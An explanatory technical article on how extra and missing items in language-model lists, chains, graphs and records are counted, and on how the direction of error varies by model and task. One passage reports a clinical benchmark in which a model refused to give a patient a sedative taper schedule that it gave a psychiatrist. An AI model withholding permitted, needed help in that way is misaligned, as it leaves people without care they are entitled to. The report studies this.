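# Extra items and missing items in language-model lists and chains: how the direction of error varies by model and task

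## What counts as an extra item and what counts as a missing one

A structured output is an answer made up of separable items, such as list members, steps or table rows. For example, a shop may ask a language model to extract every product and price from a supplier's email, or a mechanic may ask for the steps of a repair. The model can get an item's content wrong, add items that do not belong, or leave out items that do.

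OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Structured Outputs*, gives an example in which a model turns the sentence "Alice and Bob are going to a science fair on Friday" into a calendar event with a name, a date and a list of participants. The correct list is Alice and Bob. If the model returns Alice, Bob and Carol, it has over-generated, because Carol is an extra item. If it returns only Alice, it has made an omission. If it returns Alice and Rob, it has made a substitution, which is a wrong item in place of a correct one.

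All three judgements need a reference, which is the correct set used to score the output, and a decision about what counts as one item. In the calendar case the natural item is a participant. In other tasks it is a step, a label, a record or a tool call (a request that the model sends to another program). If the scorer treats the whole event as the item, one missing participant makes the entire event wrong, and nobody can tell from the score whether the model added or dropped a name. Some outputs are chains, in which the items have a required order, so a correct step can be in the wrong place. The rules for matching output to reference determine how to count such a step.

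The vocabulary for these errors is older than language models. In the early 1990s, the Message Understanding Conferences tested programs that filled database templates from news reports. In *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics*, Chinchor called a filled slot "spurious" if the answer key was blank, and called a slot "missing" if the key had a value but the program gave none. Chinchor also introduced overgeneration, the number of spurious fills divided by the total number of fills a program gave, to deter developers from trying to raise their scores by filling in too much.

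### Precision, recall and F1

Most current work reports the two errors through precision and recall. Precision is the share of produced items that are correct, and recall is the share of reference items that the model produced. In terms of counts:

precision = correct / (correct + extra)

recall = correct / (correct + missing)

Extra items lower only precision, and missing items lower only recall. A substitution lowers both because set scoring counts it as one extra item and one missing item. In *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, Chinchor and Sundheim considered this a reasonable model of many cases but not all, and they gave substitution a separate rate.

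F1 combines the two figures into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + extra + missing)

The second form matches the formula that *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses for sets written by language models, which divides twice the overlap between output and reference by the sum of their sizes. It also shows that extra and missing items enter F1 only as a sum, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

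A repair manual might list six steps for fixing a punctured bicycle tyre: take the wheel off, lever the tyre off the rim, pull out the old tube, feel inside the tyre for the thorn, fit the new tube, and pump it up. Model A gives all six steps and adds three others, such as photographing the wheel, polishing the rim and oiling the chain. Model B gives only four of the six.

| | Correct | Extra | Missing | Precision | Recall | F1 |
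|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.8 |

A makes three errors on six correct steps, and B makes two on four. Both make half an error per correct step, and any output with this ratio scores 0.8, whether its errors are extra items or missing ones. The two models would therefore tie on a leaderboard, even though a user would need to remove items from A's list and look for missing ones in B's. The balance index, a single number for the direction of a model's errors, puts A and B at opposite extremes.

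F1 is not quite indifferent to imbalance. Chinchor and Sundheim note that a system with precision and recall both at 50% beats one with 80% and 20%, although the sums are equal. But the formula is symmetrical, so it does not matter which of the two is the low one. The more general F-measure has a weight, β, for the importance of recall relative to precision:

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

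With recall twice as important as precision (β = 2), model A scores 0.91 and model B 0.71. With β = 0.5, model A scores 0.71 and model B 0.91. The weight breaks the tie, but choosing it requires first deciding which error is worse.

Other totals also hide the direction of error. Chinchor and Sundheim constructed three imaginary systems, each with 40 wrong fills out of 55 (counting half-right fills as half an error). One produced ten spurious fills and missed none, while another missed twenty and had no spurious ones. All three had an overall error rate of 73%, and only the separate rates for extra, missing and substituted fills showed which errors each system made. Chinchor and Sundheim also complained that people were starting to look only at the F-measure, which the organisers had introduced to rank systems, instead of considering precision and recall as two dimensions of performance.

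### Why the direction matters

A reader can see an extra item on the page, question where it came from and delete it. To notice a missing item, the reader has to know the right answer already or do the work again. Chen and colleagues found that the models they used as reviewers caught planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions.

Clinical software shows the same asymmetry. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) discusses tools that search a patient's record and summarise it for a doctor. Such a tool can link each statement to the note it came from, so a doctor who doubts a diagnosis in the summary can check it. A diagnosis missing from the summary has no link, and the only complete way to check for omissions is to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Roberts had interviewed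 eight clinicians for a separate, unfinished study. All eight raised invented content as a worry, but none had thought seriously about missing content until the interviewer brought it up. The sample is small, though the unanimity is suggestive.

The direction of error also affects totals. If a company counts its contracts from a list that a model extracted, extra records make the count too high and missing ones make it too low. If the list has five of each, the total is correct even though five records don't belong and five contracts are missing.

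A harmless extra step only slows a procedure down, but a missing step can make it fail. The cyclist who follows Model A's list loses a few minutes to polishing. For the cyclist who follows Model B's, the result depends on which steps are missing. Nearly anyone will notice if the list lacks "pump it up", but if it lacks "feel inside the tyre for the thorn", the new tube goes flat on the way home. Extra steps can also do harm, and a needless command that deletes a file does more damage than most omissions.

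*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' advice on 100 real medical consultation cases with specialists' ratings of 4,249 possible actions. It counted recommending an inappropriate action as an error of commission and leaving out an appropriate one as an error of omission. Depending on the model, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% if no action was recommended at all. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so checking only for inappropriate recommendations would have missed most of them. Nearly every model also had lower recall than precision. The task may partly explain this tendency toward omission, since a case with about forty rated actions gives a model many chances to leave something out.

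### Errors that look similar

Over-generation differs from fabrication, which is the invention of content that has no basis in the source. Suppose the message about the science fair also said that Carol would drive Alice and Bob home. A model that lists Carol as a participant has over-generated without inventing anybody, while a model that lists David, whom the message never mentions, has done both. The distinction matters for repair because checking each item against the source will remove David but may well leave Carol in the list. Fabrication can also occur without an extra item, such as when the model fills in a date that the message does not contain. Roberts and colleagues treat errors of precision as a wider class than hallucination, the usual word for fabrication by language models. They write that such errors at best waste the time of a user who has to read past irrelevant material.

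The number of words in an answer is a poor measure of how many items it contains. A model can write a paragraph explaining each of the six repair steps without adding an extra item, while a list of seven short phrases may contain one.

An omission differs from a refusal. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a benchmark of 60 clinical scenarios, includes a patient who takes a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop abruptly. The patient has ten days of pills left and asks for a schedule to reduce the dose. Claude Opus declined to give one in all five graded answers, but gave one in all five when the same case came as a question from a psychiatrist. Scored against a list of necessary actions, the schedule is missing from the patient's answers, but the model could produce it, so advice to look harder for missing items would not have helped. IatroBench scores harm from omission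 separately from harm from commission, and tags the reason for a missed action as safety refusal, deflection, hedging or a limit of scope.

An answer can also be empty because the model reached its limit on output length. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.2 returned 86 empty outputs, all in response to doctors, and 85 of them had reached that limit. The scoring rule counted each as the worst possible omission, so GPT-5.2 appeared to omit more when answering doctors than when answering patients. When Gringras excluded the empty outputs, the gap reversed and matched the direction of the other models' gaps. Counting cut-off answers as omissions can therefore give a result the wrong sign.

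Finally, extra and missing items should not be confused with invalid syntax. Structured output for programs is usually in JSON, a text format for named fields and lists. A developer can supply a schema that specifies the required fields and the type of value each one holds. OpenAI's service guarantees that a completed answer will fit the schema, apart from refusals, which come back in a separate field. The guide adds that such outputs "can still contain mistakes". For the calendar event, the schema ensures that a field named "participants" exists and holds a list of text strings, but not that the list contains Alice and Bob. JSON Schema's reference page *array* says that a list can have any length by default and that the empty list always passes. An empty list, a list with only Alice and a list with Alice, Bob and Carol are therefore all valid.

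A developer can set a minimum and a maximum number of members, but that helps only if the number is known before the model reads the text. If a message names a single guest, the model could meet a minimum of two only by adding someone. Required fields carry a similar risk. OpenAI warns that a model may make up values to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it.

In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between validity and correctness by asking six models to extract data from PDFs under schemas of 12 to 369 fields. For sports results, 27 of 30 outputs were valid JSON, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Their scoring separates invalid output from omissions and hallucinations, and absent fields from fields the model explicitly marked as empty. Without the first distinction, the 41 attempts in which a model returned nothing usable would look like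 very large omissions.

### A trait of the model or of the task

The direction of error is whether extra items or missing items are more common among a model's mistakes. It could depend on the model, the task, or the combination of the two. If it depended only on the model, a user could measure it once and apply the same correction to every task. If it depended only on the task, changing models would not alter it. If it depends on the combination, someone has to measure it for each pairing of model and task.

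One comparison is evidence that the direction of error is not a fixed trait of the model. In *ArticleMiner*, Jahin, Knoblock and Pujara (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a multi-stage program that extracts data from scientific papers, and sorted the errors on three collections. Extra records made up 57.0% of the errors on tables from drug discovery and 59.9% on tables from machine-learning papers. On glass compositions, extra records made up 2.7% of the errors and omissions made up 92.1%. All three tasks used the same model and general pipeline, but each had its own prompts and vocabulary.

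The direction of error can also vary within the same task. When Jahin and colleagues gave the same model the text of each paper in a single prompt with three worked examples, omissions outnumbered extra records on all three collections. On the drug-discovery tables, their percentages work out to about 312 omissions and 46 extra records with the single prompt, compared with about 113 omissions and 401 extra records with the full program. That collection has only nine papers, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the reversal is large. F1 on the same collection rose from 15.8 to 32.1 (out of 100), which does not show that the errors had shifted from mostly omissions to mostly extra records.

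## Matching an output to its reference and counting the errors

A supplier's email offers four products: steel bolts at £4.00, brass hinges at £6.50, wood glue at £3.20 and sandpaper at £2.10. A model asked to extract them returns five lines: "Steel Bolts" at £4, "brass hinge" at £6.50, wood glue at £3.20, wood glue at £3.20 again, and delivery at £5. One item is missing (the sandpaper) and two are extra (the second wood glue and the delivery charge). A scoring program reaches these counts in four steps, and a different choice at any step can change them.

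**Counting errors requires choosing a unit.** Here the unit is a product with its price, but it could be the product name alone. *STAR-OPD* (2026) extracts opinions from reviews as records with four parts: the target, the aspect of it under discussion, the sentiment, and the words that express the opinion. It scores each output four times, starting with the target alone and adding one part each time. *LitXBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting experiments from scientific papers, scores measurements, process conditions, materials and microstructures separately. Its measurement score does not depend on the material, so a hardness value attached to the wrong alloy still counts as found.

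**Normalisation** removes differences that don't matter, such as the capitals in "Steel Bolts". In ExtractBench, Ferguson and colleagues let the schema set a rule for each field: an exact match for identifiers, a margin of 0.1% for amounts, and a language model's judgement of whether names such as "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" match. Without normalisation, the bolts and the hinges would each count as two errors, one extra item and one missing item.

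If both glue lines could match the single glue entry in the reference, the duplicate would count as correct. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) therefore lets each extracted record match at most one reference record, and each reference record match at most one extracted record.

When several pairings are possible, the program can choose between them by giving every pair a similarity score. *SCRIBES* (2025), which extracts facts from web pages, uses the proportion of matching characters as the score. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) discards pairs below a threshold, then repeatedly accepts the most similar pair that remains. This "greedy" method is simple, but it can miss a valid pairing. Suppose that output item P has a similarity of 0.9 to reference item 1 and 0.8 to item 2, while Q has 0.8 to item 1 and 0.1 to item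 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the greedy method pairs P with 1 and leaves Q and item 2 unmatched, which gives one extra item and one missing item. The Hungarian algorithm, which STAR-OPD and LitXBench use, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, so it pairs P with 2 and Q with 1 and there are no errors. Ferguson and colleagues instead use a language model, which can recognise matches that a formula would miss but can also make mistakes.

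The errors are the items left unmatched. The shop's list has three matched pairs, two unmatched output items and one unmatched reference item, so precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4.

### The direction of error as an error of length

Every output item is either correct or extra, and every reference item is either matched or missing. Because each match uses one item from each side, the number of correct items is the same in both totals:

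output length = correct + extra

reference length = correct + missing

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

extra − missing = output length − reference length

The shop list has two extra items and one missing item, and it has five items where the reference has four, so both differences are 1. This equality depends on one-to-one matching. If the duplicate glue counted as correct, the list would have one extra item and one missing item, a difference of zero, even though it is one item too long. Chinchor and Sundheim constructed an imaginary system with 10 spurious fills and 20 missing ones. It produced 35 fills where the key had 45, so both differences are −10.

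The ratio of precision to recall also depends only on the two lengths, provided that at least one item is correct:

precision / recall = (correct / output length) / (correct / reference length) = reference length / output length

A reader can therefore recover the net direction from a paper that gives only precision and recall. If precision is higher, the model produced too few items overall, and if recall is higher, it produced too many. This also works for some scores that give partial credit. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) gives each matched pair of time expressions a similarity between 0 and 1. It divides the sum of these similarities by the number of output items for precision and by the number of reference items for recall, so the sum cancels out when precision is divided by recall. The comparison may not work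 if a paper averages precision and recall separately over documents.

F1 discards this information because it uses only the sum of the two lengths, while the direction lies in their difference.

Two figures restore what F1 leaves out:

balance index = (extra − missing) / (extra + missing)

length ratio = output length / reference length

The balance index runs from −1, when all the errors are omissions, to +1, when all are extra items. It is undefined when there are no errors. The length ratio is above 1 for a list that is too long and below 1 for one that is too short. In the bicycle repair example, the model that added three steps to the correct six has a balance index of +1 and a length ratio of 1.5. The model that gave only four of the six has values of −1 and 0.67.

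The length ratio measures how far the output's total is from the reference's, and the balance index measures how one-sided the errors are. They always show the same direction of error, but one can be large when the other is small. If the reference has 100 items, an output with one extra item and none missing has a length ratio of 1.01 and a balance index of +1. An output with 41 extra items and 40 missing has the same length ratio but a balance index of only +0.01.

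A little algebra gives the balance index from precision (P) and recall (R), if they come from the same pooled counts:

balance index = (R − P) / (R + P − 2PR)

For the shop's list, this is (0.75 − 0.6) / (0.75 + 0.6 − 0.9), or +0.33.

A stricter matching rule does not change the net difference, but it can move the balance index closer to zero. Each pair that no longer matches adds one extra item and one missing item. If the bolts and hinges no longer match their reference items, the shop's list has four extra items and three missing ones. The difference is still one, but the balance index falls from +0.33 to +0.14.

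Empty lists need a separate rule because calculating precision or recall would otherwise require dividing by zero. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* sets precision to zero when the output is empty and recall to zero when the reference is empty. An empty answer therefore gets the same zero precision and recall as an answer in which every item is wrong, although the empty answer only omits items. A model also scores zero when it correctly returns an empty list.

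### Chains and edit distance

Set scoring ignores order. For a chain, a program can instead find the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of edits that turns the reference into the output. An insertion is an extra step, a deletion is a missing step, and a substitution counts as a single edit.

The program builds the answer up from shorter chains. Let d(i, j) be the edit distance between the first i steps of the reference and the first j steps of the output. If one of the chains is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Otherwise, d(i, j) is the smallest of these three values:

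- d(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes reference step i
- d(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts output step j
- d(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two steps differ, which pairs them

The program fills in a grid of these values and then traces the cheapest path back through it to see which edits it used. Suppose that the reference is A B C D E and the output is A B X D F G:

| Reference | A | B | C | D | E | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
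| Output | A | B | X | D | F | G |
| Edit | match | match | substitution | match | substitution | insertion |

The edit distance is 3, made up of two substitutions and one insertion. Another alignment inserts F and substitutes G for E but gives the same counts.

For the same output, set scoring counts A, B and D as correct, X, F and G as extra, and C and E as missing. Precision is 3/6 = 0.5, recall is 3/5 = 0.6, and the balance index is (3 − 2)/5 = +0.2. An index that used only insertions and deletions would be +1, since there is one insertion and no deletion. By both methods, the output is one step too long, but a published index is hard to interpret unless the paper explains how substitutions were counted.

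If the reference is A B C D E and the output is A C B D E, set scoring gives perfect precision and recall. The edit distance is 2, because correcting the order takes two substitutions, or a deletion and an insertion. Order can matter even when every step is present. A cyclist who fits the new tube before checking the tire for the thorn may get another puncture. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) adds a separate operation for reordering and counts it the same as adding, removing or repairing an action. Its edits correct the model's plan, so an "add" marks a missing action and a "remove" marks an extra one. Like F1, the total number of edits doesn't show whether the errors were extra or missing actions.

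Checking length alone is weaker still. The output V W X Y Z has the same length as the reference A B C D E, so its length ratio is 1 even though all five steps are wrong.

Edit distance also has a bias. It finds the fewest edits that turn one chain into the other, and these may not match the errors the model made. If a model skips step C and, for an unrelated reason, adds X at the same point, the alignment records a single substitution. *Figures of merit for assessing connected-word recognisers* tested this kind of scoring on speech recognition and found that it overestimated substitutions and underestimated insertions and deletions. Edit distance can therefore hide some of the extra and missing items that determine the direction of error.

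Aligning chains by content works better than comparing them position by position, because one extra step shifts everything after it. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, asked models to copy long meaningless texts while replacing certain words according to rules. In the paper's example, a model copies the first four of seven lines, goes back to line 2, and then continues to the end, which gives 1 2 3 4 2 3 4 5 6 7. A comparison by line number marks the repeated lines as faulty versions of lines 5 to 7 and never checks the model's actual copies of those lines. Alignment by content finds all seven lines in order, with three insertions.

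Kutomanov aligned all of GPT-4o mini's answers this way and counted 5,470,049 matched words, 1,639,202 insertions and 1,077,371 omissions. A matched position may contain a wrong word, so most substitutions count as matches rather than as insertions or omissions. The balance index is +0.21. The length ratio is 1.09, so the model wrote about 9% more words than the task required.

### Graphs

A tool plan can be a graph rather than a simple chain, where each node is a tool and each edge shows that one tool depends on another. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) evaluates such plans with two scores. Node F1 compares the tools in the output with those in the reference. Edge F1 compares the connections, and an edge is correct only if the tools at both ends are right.

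One extra node can cause several edge errors. Suppose the right plan is to download a recording, transcribe it and translate the transcript. The model adds noise reduction between the download and the transcription. One node is extra and none is missing, so node F1 is 0.86 and the balance index for nodes is +1. But the edge from download to transcription is missing, and there are two extra edges, one into noise reduction and one out of it. Edge F1 is 0.4, and the balance index for edges is only +0.33.

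The number of edge errors grows with the number of connections. *PulseBench-Tab* (2026) treats a table as a graph whose edges run from cells to their neighbours on the right and below. An extra row at the bottom of a five-column table adds four edges within the row and five from the row above, so it counts as nine errors when scored by edges and one when scored by rows.

A wrong tool makes every edge that touches it wrong, which complicates comparisons between node F1 and edge F1. On chains of AI tools from the Hugging Face platform, GPT-4 had a node F1 of 80.8 and an edge F1 of 55.7. Shen and colleagues concluded from gaps like this that connecting tools is harder for models than choosing them. Wrong tools account for only part of the gap. *ToolLIFT* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a node F1 of 98.7 and an edge F1 of 64.8 for its planner on a benchmark of unfamiliar tools. With so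 few wrong tools, most of the edge errors probably come from wrong connections between the right ones.

Node F1 can also miss repeated calls. You and colleagues calculate it from sets, so a plan that calls the same search tool three times instead of once still appears correct. To train their planner, they use a reward based on multisets, which keep count of repeats. For each kind of tool, the number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the plan and the reference. Three searches against one would give one match and two extra items.

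### Records and empty fields

A record raises a different problem, because a field can exist and still have no value. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish three states: a value is present, the field is explicitly null (marked as empty), or the field is absent from the output. For example, a company may want the pet deposit from each of its leases:

| Reference | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | £500 | Correct |
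| £500 | £450 | Wrong value |
| £500 | Field absent | Omission |
| £500 | Null | Wrong statement that there is no deposit |
| Null | £500 | Hallucination |
| Null | Null | Correct statement that there is no deposit |

ExtractBench calls the error in the third row an "omission" and the one in the fifth a "hallucination". In the fourth row the value is also lost, but the output contains a statement that someone can check against the lease. "Hallucination" can be too strong for the fifth row, because the model may have copied a real £500 from another clause.

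These states also affect the length ratio. If the schema requires every field, the output and the reference have the same number of fields, so the ratio is 1 whatever the model puts in them. The scorer has to count filled values to see whether the model gave too many or too few.

Chinchor and Sundheim did not score rows that were empty in both the output and the reference, because a program that rarely fills anything in would otherwise get credit for many of its blanks. Counting those blanks as correct would have changed the rank of all 17 systems in one of the earlier evaluations.

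A scorer must also decide whether a whole missing record counts as one error or as one error for every field inside it. Chinchor and Sundheim's software calculated totals with and without the contents of unmatched records. In their sample report, there were 1,624 spurious fills and 1,039 missing ones without those contents, and 5,405 and 3,621 with them. Including the contents more than tripled the number of these errors, but the balance index only fell from +0.22 to +0.20.

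### How the unit can reverse the sign

The direction of error is more likely to depend on the counting unit when extra and missing records differ in size. Suppose a model adds two invoices with one line each and leaves out one invoice with ten lines. Counting by invoice gives two extra items and one missing item, for a balance index of +0.33. Counting by line gives two extra and ten missing, for an index of −0.67.

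In Kutomanov's data, the direction of error reverses depending on whether words or incidents are counted. By words, GPT-4o mini's answers had more insertions than omissions, with a balance index of +0.21. Kutomanov also counted the separate incidents in which the model lost its place. It cut the text off 423 times, skipped forward 414 times, went back to an earlier passage 80 times, and got stuck in a loop 77 times, which gives an index of −0.68. The two counts probably differ because a loop can repeat a line or a word hundreds of times, so a few loops can add more words than many skipped passages remove.

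The sign of the error can also change depending on whether we count rules or the things those rules allow. A test suite is a list of checks, written as code, that a program has to pass. Chen and colleagues asked models to write suites for the 164 programming problems in HumanEval+ from the problem descriptions alone. They ran the suites on 1,560 candidate programs that the benchmark's own tests had accepted and 904 that those tests had rejected. Suites by four Qwen2.5 models rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones.

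For the largest of the four models, these rates work out to about 900 correct programs rejected and 31 wrong ones accepted, a balance index of −0.93. Yet the suites contained extra requirements, such as raising an error for inputs not mentioned in the description. A program has to pass every check, so an extra requirement can only shrink the set of accepted programs. Extra items in the suite therefore become missing items in the accepted set. Leaving out a check can only let more programs through.

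Many checks also used a sensible input but expected the wrong result. This is a substitution rather than an extra item, but like an invented requirement, it makes the accepted set too small. Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong expected results in the 14-billion-parameter model's suites with those of a program known to be correct. The share of suites that accepted this program rose from 21% to 69%, and every suite that still rejected it contained an invented demand for an error. Wrong results alone therefore explain the rejections by about half of the suites, and invented demands affect at least 31%.

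Another way to filter test suites is to run each one on a program known to be correct and keep those that accept it. Between 20% and 39% of the Qwen2.5 suites passed this check, depending on the model, and those that passed rejected only about 1% to 5% of the other correct programs.

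## How a model decides that a list is finished

Whether an output has more extra items than missing ones depends on its length, and so on when the model stops writing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how output usually ends. The model learns in training to produce a special end token, and the software stops when that token appears or when the output reaches a maximum length. In a JSON list, the choice between stopping and continuing comes before the end token, when the model writes either a closing bracket or a comma after an item.

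The probability of a complete list is the product of each item's probability, given the items before it, and the probability of stopping after the last one. Chen and colleagues write this as a formula, which in plainer notation is:

P(list) = P(item 1) × P(item 2 | item 1) × … × P(item k | items 1 to k − 1) × P(stop | items 1 to k)

The vertical bar means "given", and every factor also depends on the prompt. Suppose a model lists the participants from the message about the science fair, and begins with Alice with probability 0.95. After Alice, it gives Bob a probability of 0.85 and stopping a probability of 0.10. After Alice and Bob, it stops with probability 0.9. The correct list then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, and the list with only Alice has a probability of 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095.

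Without the last factor, the first product would be 0.81, the probability that the list begins with Alice and Bob, including lists that go on to Carol. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which measures how models choose numbers, uses the same formula and gives a similar reason for the stopping factor. The answer "17" begins with "1", so without that factor the probability of "1" would include the probability of "17".

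### A constant chance of stopping

Suppose the correct list has ten items. A model writes these ten before any that don't belong, and it has a 0.1 chance of stopping after each item. Its lists have ten items on average (1/0.1), but to reach the tenth item it has to continue nine times in a row, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 39%. About 61% of its lists therefore have fewer than ten items, 35% have more than ten, and 4% have exactly ten.

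So a model can produce lists of the right average length and still leave out some items and add extra ones. Here the average list has 3.5 missing items and 3.5 extra ones, which gives a balance index of zero over all the items, but about seven lists are too short for every four that are too long. Precision and recall, pooled over many lists, are both 0.65, even though the model never puts a wrong item in the first ten places.

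A useful model is much more likely to stop at the end of a list than in the middle. Suppose the correct list has ten items, and the chance of stopping is 0.01 after each of the first nine and 0.9 after each item from the tenth onwards. Then 82% of the lists are exactly right, 9% are too short and 9% are too long. If the correct list has 100 items, and the chance of stopping is 0.01 after each of the first 99 and 0.9 after each later item, 63% of the lists are too short and only 4% are too long. The risk of stopping early accumulates with each item, so missing items can be the more common error on long lists even if the model is just as reliable at each step.

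These figures assume that the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. With greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. If the stopping probability stayed at 0.1, stopping would never be the most probable choice, and the list would run to the length limit. A small change in the stopping probability therefore has no effect unless it changes which token is most probable, and then it can add or remove many items.

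### Judging words and listing them

A model might leave out an item because it fails to identify the item as belonging, or it might classify the item correctly when asked and still omit it from the list. Chen and colleagues separated these two possibilities with 240 problems, each containing 15 English words and one of four rules: the word contains a double letter, has at least eight letters, contains "th", or ends in "s". In one version, the model answers yes or no for each word separately. In the other, it sees all 15 words and lists the ones that qualify. A program can check every answer, so the answer key has no gaps.

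Chen and colleagues repeated the test with whole numbers, using rules such as "is even" and "is prime". The table gives F1 for four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, where 3B means three billion parameters:

| Model | Listing words | Judging words | Listing numbers | Judging numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
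| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Larger models did better at both judging and listing, but their listing scores stayed below their judging scores. The difference was clearer on the number problems than on the word problems, because the models judged numbers almost perfectly but scored more than 0.2 lower when listing them. Other model families also scored lower at listing on the word problems, with gaps from 0.04 for Mistral-7B to 0.34 for Phi-4.

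In a further control, Chen and colleagues asked the models to write the rule as a short Python function, which a program then applied to the 15 words. F1 rose to 0.999 for the 3B model, 0.978 for the 7B and 0.999 for the 14B. The smallest model could therefore state the rule almost perfectly, even though it failed to list the words that satisfied it. Writing the function was fairly easy, since the prompt already contained the rule and the model only had to restate it in code. This method would not help with a task such as listing every synonym of a word.

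How much of the gap comes from deciding when to stop? One answer comes from a third version of the task, in which the model labels every word yes or no within a single answer. It can't pass over a word, and it has to continue to the fifteenth. For this comparison, Chen and colleagues scored the words that received a yes as if they were a list:

| Model | List the qualifying words | Label all 15 in one answer | Judge each word separately |
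|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Labelling every word removed nearly the whole gap for the 72B model. The 7B model gained much less, and most of its loss came from making 15 decisions in one answer rather than one at a time.

A similar control used a JSON form with a true-or-false box for each word. Compared with free lists of the same words, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.30 for the 3B model, from 0.34 to 0.36 for the 7B and from 0.40 to 0.53 for the 14B. These gains closed between 7% and 36% of the gap between free lists and separate judging, although about 12% of the 7B model's forms were unreadable, which lowered its score. The form also removes the need to copy a selection of words, which the 3B model did poorly. In its free lists, 42% of the output was words that were not among the 15 presented,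 compared with 5% for the 7B model and 1% for the 14B. A badly chosen stopping point therefore cannot explain most of the gap for these smaller models.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate work before it answers, had a larger effect. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 for listing and 0.93 for judging, a gap of 0.259. With a low level of reasoning, on 120 of the problems, it scored 0.976 and 0.984, a gap of 0.008, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 4.8's gap fell from 0.080 to 0.035. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra text lets a model apply the rule to one word at a time. This explanation fits the results from labelling every word, but it is an inference from the scores.

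Reasoning helped less reliably when the models wrote test suites, where the prompt gives no simple rule to apply. It raised the share of correct programs that Opus 4.8's suites accepted from 49% to 79%. For GPT-5.1, the share went from 39% to 32%, a difference small enough to be chance. Precision stayed above 95% for both models, so most errors were still omissions, meaning correct programs that the suites rejected.

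### Which way the lists were wrong

Chen and colleagues report only F1 for the main word problems, but they give average list lengths in a smaller comparison of Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Correct lists averaged 4.89 words. The precision, recall and balance index below are estimates calculated from the lengths and F1, as if the average F1 came from pooled counts.

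| Version and prompt | F1 | Words per list | Precision (est.) | Recall (est.) | Balance index (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, plain text | 0.384 | 8.50 | 0.30 | 0.53 | +0.44 |
| After tuning, plain text | 0.382 | 6.78 | 0.33 | 0.46 | +0.26 |
| After tuning, chat format | 0.417 | 5.49 | 0.39 | 0.44 | +0.10 |

All three sets of lists were too long on average, with more extra words than missing ones, although Chen and colleagues describe omission as the dominant error across their study. The comparison was meant to test whether instruction tuning causes poor listing by rewarding short answers. With the same plain prompt, tuning shortened the average list by 1.7 words but hardly changed F1, so the tuned model made fewer extra-item errors and more omissions. This is good evidence that training after the first stage can change where a model stops, at least for one model at one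 size, but it doesn't show which part of that training was responsible.

The evidence for the larger models is more indirect. When Chen and colleagues sampled one list per problem at random instead of decoding greedily, recall was 0.59 for the 14B model and 0.54 for the 72B. Both figures are above the greedy F1 of 0.48. Since F1 always lies between precision and recall, this suggests that precision was lower and the lists were too long. The 7B model's sampled recall was 0.38, slightly below its greedy F1 of 0.41, which would suggest that precision was higher and the lists were too short. These comparisons are inconclusive because they set recall from random sampling against F1 from greedy decoding.

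The same sampling experiment shows that the models could produce many of the words they had omitted. After 16 attempts, the combined lists contained 71% of the correct words for the 7B model and 84% for the 72B model. Combining lists raises recall but also collects the extra words from each list.

The direction of error also changes with the task. Chen and colleagues asked the 14B model for every word with a given meaning and scored the lists against WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Precision was 0.15 and recall 0.45, so the lists were far too long. They also asked the same model for every number in a range that met a rule, such as the numbers between 20 and 80 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. On 60 such rules, precision was 0.987 and recall 0.926, which shows a slight tendency to omit items. WordNet lacks some genuine synonyms, which makes the first precision figure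 too low, but it would have to lack a great many to account for lists that long. The scorer ignored any number above 100, which may have made the second precision figure too high.

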